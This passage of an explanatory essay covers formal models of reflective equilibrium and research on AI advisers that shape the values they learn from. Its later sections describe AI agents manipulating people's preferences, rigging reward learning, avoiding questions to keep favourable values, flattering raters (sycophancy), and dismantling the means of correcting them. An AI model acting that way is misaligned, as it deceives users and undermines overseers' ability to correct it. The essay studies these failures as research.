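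Another weakness of systematicity is that any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score, however little follows from it. This is why "the family may see her location" scored as high on that measure as the general rule. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, a chapter in Freivogel and Cacean's study, identifies this as a probable reason why so many runs of the original model end with a one-principle theory. About 58% of the model's distinct stopping points had such a theory. The theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else at only about 17% of the stopping points.

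### How often the program finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues tried the program on seven sentences, including two principles that contradict each other. In one of their examples, the person starts with five commitments that don't imply one another. Some follow from one principle and some from the other. Two theories tie at the first step, so the program chooses between them at random, and the choice affects which principle the person ends up with. Both outcomes are full equilibria with the same score.

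They then ran the program from 500 random sets of initial commitments on the same seven sentences. It stopped at a highest-scoring combination in 95% of cases, and three quarters of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random 500 times in their four worked examples, the figures were 88% and 65%.

Those rates come from one small network of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean generated 200 networks at random, with between six and nine sentences each, not counting negations. Their *Introduction* describes 20 sets of initial commitments for each size of sentence pool, 36 combinations of weights, and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 setups. The program sometimes breaks ties at random, so they followed each possible choice separately, and the setups branched into more than four million runs. They had to cut off 2,765 setups that branched too often or ran too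 long.

Freivogel and Cacean see no particular motivation for the squaring, and two of the versions leave it out. Two versions restrict the search so that the person can change their attitude to only one sentence at a time. The original program can replace every commitment in a single step, which no human could do. A published reconstruction of a famous article on trolley cases uses 25 sentences. With that many, the original program would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision.

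The results appear in the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*.

| Version | Distinct stopping points that had the highest available score | Highest-scoring combinations that some run reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Without squaring | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence at a time | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence at a time, without squaring | 45% | 14% |

The versions that move one sentence at a time are closer to how Oona reflected, but they did clearly worse than the original. They also reached a highest-scoring combination less often as the pool grew, which is discouraging because they are meant for larger pools. The results vary a lot around these averages, though. When systematicity outweighs account, the version in the last row stops at a highest-scoring combination about as often as the original does.

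All four versions removed contradictions fairly well. But Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* does not rank them overall, because their performance depends so much on the weights, the arguments and the size of the pool. It adds that results from such small pools are not a solid basis for predictions about larger ones.

### How far different starting points converge

Another set of simulations used the original program to compare people who start from different views. It covered 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, each with two random sets of initial commitments. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

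Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and about 77% of those led to only one. The others could lead to several full equilibria, even with the same person, arguments and weights. Agreement between two people was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and it was the same one for both people in 648 pairs, or about 27%.

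People often moved closer to each other's views without reaching full agreement. At the start, only 7% of pairs held views that could all be true together, compared with 31% at the equilibria they reached. Part of this increase came from each person removing inconsistencies from their own views, since a pair counts as incompatible whenever either person's initial commitments are inconsistent.

A further test tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but these reached only about 22 different equilibria. The method therefore narrowed the combinations of views that a person could end up with. But in all 30 networks, for every sentence in the pool, some starting points led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

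These simulated people never talked to each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to find out when a community would come to share an equilibrium. Even when they ensured that each member reached one and put many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. They conclude that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to get convergence both within one person and between people.

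### What seven sentences can show

The model does show that the method can be stated consistently. It also separates the steps a person follows from the state they hope to reach, which informal descriptions conflate. A person could follow the rules perfectly and stop short of the best state, or begin at the best state by luck. Beisbart and colleagues point out that philosophers have said little about whether the steps or the state would justify a view, and they themselves lean towards the state.

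A few thousand runs of the simulations are also enough to refute general claims about mutual adjustment, such as that it must lead everyone to the same view or that it can never bring people closer.

The simulations are much weaker evidence of how often real people would converge. The percentages describe randomly generated networks, whereas human moral views come from shared biology, upbringing and argument. Two neighbours who disagree about insurers probably start with far more in common than two random sets of sentences do. But they also hold far more beliefs, and each additional one gives them another chance to diverge. I don't know which effect is larger, and the simulations measure neither.

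Several of the model's simplifications matter for Ruth. She can't think of a new principle or learn a new argument, because the pool and the arguments are fixed. Unlike Oona, she can't be surer of one commitment than another, though Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. The basic model also describes narrow equilibrium, though one can build background theories into the arguments.

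The score also does not depend on what the sentences mean. If we swapped a sentence with its negation throughout the pool, the arguments and the initial commitments, every number would stay the same. A person who started with a tidy set of cruel commitments could therefore score as well as one who started with a tidy set of kind ones. This is a numerical version of the old objection from unreasonable starting points.

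### Proposals for language models

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers of large language models already do something like this without using the name. They start with a mass of human text, full of conflicting and often bad moral judgements. They filter it by training the model on carefully chosen examples and on people's rankings of its answers, add general principles, stress-test the result, and repeat. Brophy thinks wide reflective equilibrium describes this process better than a picture in which the developer writes down moral axioms and the machine deduces the rest.

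The resemblance is incomplete. In constitutional AI, a training method introduced by the company Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles. According to Brophy, such methods often don't let principles and judgements revise each other. The model may interpret a principle flexibly, but the list stays the same. In the terms of Beisbart and colleagues, the program runs only the step that revises commitments. If the list contained the rule about sharing information for a benefit, training could reverse the refusal of the insurer but could not revise the rule in light of that refusal.

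Brophy proposes making the principles revisable too, and suggests that even strict programmed rules could work if they carried a lot of weight but remained open to change. The proposal does not specify whose judgements would guide the revisions. A company's staff can already rewrite a list of principles after seeing answers they dislike. The model's answers then lead to changes in the principles, but they serve only as test cases, and the equilibrium is between the principles and the staff's judgements. The model's own judgements would need some credibility before they could be used to change the list, but they come partly from training on an earlier version of that list.

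Brophy also replies to the worry that there may be many equilibria. He says people can compare them by simplicity, scope, explanatory power and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories. This would sometimes help, but in the seven-sentence example the two opposed endings had the same score, even though the score already included simplicity.

Brophy's two-way revision is a proposal, while some related methods that do less already exist as working systems. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train language models to follow whatever principles they are given. The trained models got better at following principles they had not met in training, and the improvement carried over to new subject areas. People can also read a model's written reasoning to see how it applied a principle to a particular question. The paper mentions that this could support reflective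 equilibrium, since people could try out one list of principles after another and quickly see what each leads to. The experiments tested how well models follow principles, and revising the principles would be up to the people using the models.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) comes closer to running the method itself. It presents algorithms that make a language model's outputs more coherent, and treats reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of this process. It cites Beisbart and colleagues' model as an early attempt to formalise that state, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness in theory and in experiments.

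This partly answers Brandt's objection. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they have an independent source of right answers. A language model has read a lot of mostly reliable text about subjects such as geography, so agreement among its beliefs about geography is some evidence that they are true, as it was with the somewhat reliable witnesses. Whether its moral judgements also start out somewhat reliable is the point in dispute, and a gain in factual accuracy doesn't settle it.

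A more basic doubt is whether optimisation of any kind amounts to reflective equilibrium. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts the comparison as a useful analogy for how training reconciles competing moral aims. But it points out that optimisation searches for the best solution to an objective already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium revises the principles and judgements themselves. The formal model partly escapes this criticism because its theory and commitments both change, but its scoring formula stays fixed. When the formula gave Ruth a higher mark for forgetting her views about her family, I took that as a reason to distrust the formula. Ruth could distrust it too, but the program has no step in which she can change the weights.

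## When the AI's help changes the judgements it learns from

Beisbart and colleagues' program takes a person's initial commitments as given. But an adviser that talks to Ruth can change her initial commitments, and so can anyone else who reaches her before she reflects. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, after careful thought, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them.

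An AI whose goal is whatever a person concludes after deliberating has no reason to warn them about the advertisement. By the person's later standards, the outcome is excellent and the AI ought to help with the paperclips. The person can review their five years of thinking without finding a step they object to.

A delegate in the chain, choosing between possible versions of tomorrow's self, faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They can see that one version has missed a meal, but not that another spent the afternoon with a clever manipulator or caught a virus that will slowly alter their values.

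Honest answers from the AI don't solve this. Christiano and colleagues assume only that the AI answers questions about things the person understands, and the person can't tell a plan that works for reasons they can't follow from one that works by luck. Christiano and colleagues think the methods they study probably can't produce a more ambitious AI that would tell people whenever something they would disapprove of had influenced their decisions. They rely instead on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody is trying to achieve it. For example, most ten-second advertisements don't change anyone's life, so the marketer had to search for one that would.

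### Other worlds and other judges

Before the advertisement came on, the person could have watched any of a thousand others and had no strong preference among them. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the versions of the person who would have watched each one. All but the version who saw the marketer's advertisement think a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. If the AI goes by the average verdict across worlds that looked equally good beforehand, that one version in a thousand has almost no effect. This method doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works, or even to know that it was manipulative.

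The comparison must also cover what the marketer might have done instead, because if he has already bought the airtime, the advertisement appears whatever the AI does. The AI may know that a marketer is at work but not which advertisements he considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI that can foresee the effects of his efforts in general terms could also foresee, just as generally, what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain.

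The AI itself may be the manipulator, since making future people easy to please may take less effort than competing for resources on their behalf. The outside judge guards against this because she doesn't live in the world she evaluates. Suppose honest work leads to a world that both its inhabitants and an outsider would rate 7 out of 10, while persuasion leads to one that its inhabitants would rate 10 and an outsider 2. Using the outsider's ratings instead of the inhabitants' would lead the AI to choose honest work over persuasion. Christiano and colleagues describe this use of an outside judge as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018.

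An outside judge removes the reward for persuading the inhabitants, but someone may already have persuaded the judge. Ruth can't be an outsider to an advertisement she saw last year, so she would need the comparison across worlds as well. Christiano has also pointed out that judges might rate their own world much better than the alternatives, in which case the scores would partly reflect where each judge lived.

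### Bad air

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own comparison. In it, a slight change in the composition of the air drives people mad, so gradually that by the time anything has gone wrong, an observer can no longer recognise it. An AI that imagines many possible atmospheres, all of which look equally good to people beforehand, will find that people go mad in most of them and that ordinary air is the exception. If the AI judges by the average verdict, it will therefore treat madness as the correct result of deliberation and sanity as a suspicious anomaly.

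The comparison treats rarity as a sign of manipulation, but sound reasoning may also depend on rare conditions. Christiano and colleagues presume in favour of the average but let arguments override it, such as the argument that one atmosphere is most like the one humans have always lived in. They don't favour whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include the marketer. The AI could keep people in familiar conditions where possible and change things slowly, without needing to know why unfamiliar air is dangerous.

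This advice works well for air but is less helpful for reflection, which usually requires unfamiliar conditions. No human has ever thought for a thousand years or had an AI to answer every question. Good arguments can be rare too. If one book in a thousand would show Ruth a serious mistake in her views, averaging over all thousand would give that discovery as little weight as the paperclips. Someone has to look at what the book contains to know whether it is more like the discovery or the paperclips.

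### Cake or death

Another approach is to examine the learner's motives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an AI agent that learns its values by asking people questions while already acting on the values it has. If it can predict people's answers, its present values may give it a reason to influence those answers. It could ask people when they are tired, use leading questions, or choose its examples. People judge the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley case differently, so an agent that generalises from such cases could ask about whichever version is likelier to get the answer its present values favour.

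Armstrong works through a problem called "Cake or Death", after a comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gets one point for each cake or death if that option is the right one. Before acting, it may ask people which is right, and their answer will settle the question.

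If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 1.5, half of 3, because its values are undecided. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. If it scores those futures by its present values, they are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. If it instead scores each future by the values it would have there, they are worth 1 and 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

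That repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it already knows that people will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it remains officially undecided and can collect 1.5 points for three deaths, so knowing the answer leads it to avoid the question. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have asked readily, and might have accepted some loss to get the answer.

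Armstrong's solution borrows a rule about evidence. Someone who knows that tomorrow's newspaper will convince them it rained should already believe it. Likewise, an agent that knows which values it will learn should already have them. Under this rule, which Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics", the probability the agent expects to give to a value later must equal the probability it gives now, whatever the agent does. An adviser that is 70% sure Ruth cares more about privacy than convenience may ask a question that is equally likely to leave it 90% or 50% sure. But it must not be able to choose between a question it expects to leave it 90% sure and one it expects to leave it 50% sure.

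Even an agent that satisfies this rule may prefer not to learn which option is right. Suppose the agent will soon learn which is easier, baking cakes or killing people, and a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is whichever is harder. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right overall, so the agent still satisfies the rule. But if it listens, it will do one difficult thing for 1 point instead of three easy things for an expected 1.5, so it prefers not to listen. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including facts about which option is easier. He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this requirement.

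He also offers a rougher design that compensates the agent with extra points when its goal changes. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its present goal and only 3 from a new one. It would normally resist the change. If the goal changes, Armstrong's formula subtracts the 3 points the agent expects from the new goal and adds the 10 it expected from the old one. The agent expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the change, and afterwards it pursues the new goal.

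An adviser of this kind would gain nothing by steering Ruth's answers. But it would also have no incentive to learn from them, and it might dismantle the means of correcting it if it needed the parts for something else. Although it is indifferent to what Ruth comes to value, it may still influence this accidentally, for example by putting one button above another.

### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these problems in general terms. It covers an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores its conduct, while already acting to get a high score. The learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects, on average, to learn. The process is uninfluenceable if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover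 but not alter.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer decides the career. A banker scores 10 and a doctor scores 1.

| What the parents would answer | What the child does by choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Discovers a settled fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each banker or doctor with equal chances, independently | Leaves the odds alone but may change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
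| The mother banker, the father doctor | Picks a career | Riggable |

A process can be impossible to rig and still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent scores a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it scores a point if its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half under either rule, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent changes the rule.

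In the riggable case, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get the answer that scores higher. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's 10 points minus 1 is more than a doctor's 1 point.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one square north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one square south. The agent can ask the father, who is close, or the mother, who is further away, and each move lowers the score by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which learns from whichever parent it asks first, with one whose goal is fixed by what the mother would say. The scores below are for each agent's best strategy.

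| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Correct score | Correct score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother to hear what it already expects | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

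In the middle row, the standard agent can predict that both parents will say "doctor". While it avoids them, it counts as half a banker, and the money is worth 5 points to it. These are tiny invented worlds, so the scores don't measure how often real systems behave this way. But an ordinary learning algorithm found this behaviour, so it doesn't require malice or unusual intelligence.

### What Ruth would have said

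The better-behaved agent uses a remedy that Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If we tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can learn the goal but can't change it. If we tell it to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own goal. If we instead tell it to pursue what would have been in the envelope an hour from now had we never switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so won't change its goal.

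Ruth's adviser could similarly aim at the answers she would have given on Friday if it had never spoken to her. It would then gain nothing if the summaries it showed her changed her views. But it would also ignore anything she learned from it. If she changed her mind about insurers because the adviser had accurately explained how they use driving records, it would still act on the views she would have held without the explanation. Its makers could instead have it aim, for example, at the answers she would have given if it had told her only the facts. They would then have to decide which kinds of help to include, and that is part of choosing a way of reflecting.

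Armstrong and colleagues note another drawback. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Ruth may reasonably want to correct her adviser halfway through, but if she can change the learning process, the adviser could persuade her to change it in the adviser's favour.

The remedy also requires that the adviser cannot influence the imagined Ruth. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's simulated person, the worry was that even someone who exists only in a definition might study the AI and adopt a standard that suits it, and the reply was to keep the AI out of the program.

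This reply works as long as nobody in the program models the AI. But the people in the program have a good reason to model it, because they can hardly check that their definition works without considering what an AI would do with it. The actual Ruth can't exclude her adviser, because she uses it every day.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An AI adviser can cause trouble even if its only goal is accuracy. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, people's behaviour shifts in response, and the developers optimise the model again on the new data.

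Suppose the adviser forecasts whether Ruth will share her driving record with the insurer, and shows her the forecast. Without one, she would agree half the time. Seeing one moves her chance of agreeing 60% of the way towards it. If f is the forecast and p is her chance of agreeing, then

p = 0.5 + 0.6(f − 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.6f.

The adviser's penalty is the squared difference between f and the outcome, which is 1 if she agrees and 0 if she refuses. The numbers are invented.

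| Forecast that she will agree | Chance that she agrees | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable from optimal predictions. A forecast of 50% is stable because it is the best forecast of the behaviour it brings about. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that a stable predictor induces can't refute the claim that it is the best. If the adviser keeps replacing its forecast with the rate at which Ruth agrees, the forecast will approach 50% from any starting point, because the rule is a contraction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes stable predictions as calibrated to the outcomes they induce rather than to past data.

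An optimal forecast has the lowest penalty once we count the behaviour that each forecast would cause. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability is judged on the data one has induced, while optimality requires a comparison with the data that other forecasts would have induced. The optimal forecasts here are 0% and 100%. Both are inaccurate, since Ruth then agrees 20% and 80% of the time respectively, but their penalties are lower because they make her more predictable. The stable forecast has the highest penalty of all. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding stable points also end up at the worst available prediction.

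Suppose the adviser shows Ruth its forecast repeatedly, and each showing moves her 60% of the remaining distance towards it. After ten showings of "100%", she refuses only about once in 19,000 times. If she follows the forecast completely, then p = f, and the adviser has a perfect record with a penalty of zero. It would have the same record if it had forecast 0% and she had always refused. Accuracy doesn't favour either forecast, so an insurer that paid for the software could choose between them. Every forecast is now stable too, as in the earlier case where f(x) = x.

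An adviser's success in predicting Ruth's later answers is therefore poor evidence that it has learned what she values. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows how to find predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no feasible computation could distinguish from the true outcomes. If the adviser hid its forecast from Ruth until she had answered, its accuracy would be evidence about her, at least until its earlier advice had changed what she was likely to say.

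### Eight ways to score a changing person

Most advisers are supposed to satisfy people as well as predict them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of an AI's choices so that the AI's actions can change the person's preferences as well as the world. The same event may then score differently depending on which of the person's preferences the AI uses.

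In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores minus 100 points by his present preferences. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one scores plus 100 by his new preferences. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him theories is equally good over two steps and 100 points better over three. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it will therefore convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

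Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the AI. The table shows what the AI would do to Bob under each one if he started with no interest in conspiracies.

| Preferences that score the AI | What happens to Bob | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| His at each moment | The AI converts him | Later pleasure can outweigh any early objection |
| His at the end | The AI converts him, even with only one step | Earlier objections don't count |
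| His at the start | The AI leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| Those he would have had without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | He can't benefit from growth that the AI makes possible |
| His at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The AI leaves him alone | The ban often rules out nearly everything |
| His at the present step only | The AI leaves him alone | Influence that pays at once is still worthwhile |
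| One set chosen by the designer | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| All those he could have, each compared with doing nothing | The AI leaves him alone | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can lead it to change those preferences, even though this way of scoring seems the safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though his preferences have changed and he is now miserable.

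Making the AI plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. It protects Bob, because the first conspiracy theory loses more than it gains. But clickbait pleases people immediately and only later makes them distrust the system, so an AI that looks one step ahead keeps serving it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

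They place CEV among the proposals in which the designer chooses one set of preferences as correct. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour. But choosing them is a moral decision, and the formal model doesn't make it any easier. The model also assumes that the AI knows every set of preferences Bob could have and how each would arise, while a real adviser would know much less.

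### Flattery, and a model's opinion of its own training

Developers commonly train language models by having people compare finished answers and rewarding the model for the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles scoring by a person's final preferences, because the raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can then earn more reward by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or leaving out something awkward. Carroll and colleagues cite sycophancy in language models and clickbait in recommendation systems as documented cases that fit their analysis.

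Evidence can fit the analysis without confirming it. Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that each way of scoring can fail, and leave tests with real human data to future work. Satisfaction ratings can't supply the missing evidence, since a converted Bob would give high ones. Researchers would need to compare people who had used an adviser with similar people who hadn't, and ask both groups about things the adviser had no part in choosing.

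People can also influence the model. Suppose a company trains a language model on a document that sets out the values the model should have, then asks whether the model agrees with it. If the training worked, the answer will probably be yes. This resembles a person endorsing a self-ratifying procedure after going through it.

The strength of that approval as evidence depends on whether the model would also have approved a worse document. Suppose that after training a model endorses 98% of good documents and 96% of bad ones, and that the company initially thinks its document is equally likely to be good or bad. The model's endorsement raises the chance that the document is good from 50% to about 50.5%. An objection lowers it to about 33%, because the model objects to 4% of bad documents and only 2% of good ones. The company should therefore take objections seriously and give agreement very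 little weight. It can learn more from the model's reasons, which people can check, or from a model that was never trained on the document.

### Telling help from manipulation

If a person's later approval can't distinguish help from manipulation, we need another way to tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case isn't enough. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved, the scores could stay the same, at minus 100 for the first lesson and plus 100 for each one after it, yet many people would now want the AI to continue. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the lessons and the conspiracy theories alike.

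The cautious rule in the last row of the table does treat them alike, by forbidding both. It allows the AI to influence Bob only if every version of him would be at least as well off, by that version's own preferences, as if the AI had done nothing. The rule is worth using where mistakes would be permanent. As a general standard, it would also forbid much of education and therapy, which often aim to change people.

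Asking Bob beforehand allows the AI to do more. If he requests piano lessons and asks the AI to keep him at it, the AI is carrying out his wishes when it ignores his complaints. But earlier consent can't always settle what the AI should do either. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. Her later request may be a moment of weakness or a considered change of mind. It is worse if the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied. She ends up content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

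The difference between the two Alices' histories suggests asking why the adviser influenced Ruth. The paperclip marketer chose his advertisement because of the conclusion it would produce. A good teacher chooses an explanation because it is accurate and clear, and would use it even if the student then disagreed. Ruth's makers could ask whether the adviser would have shown her the same summary if it had expected it to move her the other way. This test fits Christiano and colleagues' observation that manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it, and doesn't depend on Ruth's opinion afterwards.

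An adviser that never considers its effect on Ruth passes the test but can still harm her by accident, as the air does. The test also rules out some legitimate help, because if Ruth wants to stop smoking, she will want whichever true facts are most likely to put her off cigarettes. The test therefore works best together with her earlier consent. The adviser may aim at a change she asked for, but should otherwise choose what to tell her without regard to which setting she will end up with.

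An adviser might still recommend the novel that would turn Ruth into an egoist simply because it is a good book, without having any interest in the result or saying anything false. Nobody would have manipulated her, but whether the change was an improvement would remain open. For her privacy settings, the adviser can keep a record of her first answers, show her where the new ones differ, and ask before it acts on them. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people help friends whose wishes are changing even though they have no theory of which wishes should count. Friends do get this wrong, but each usually affects only a few people, whereas a single adviser could make the same mistake with everyone who uses it.
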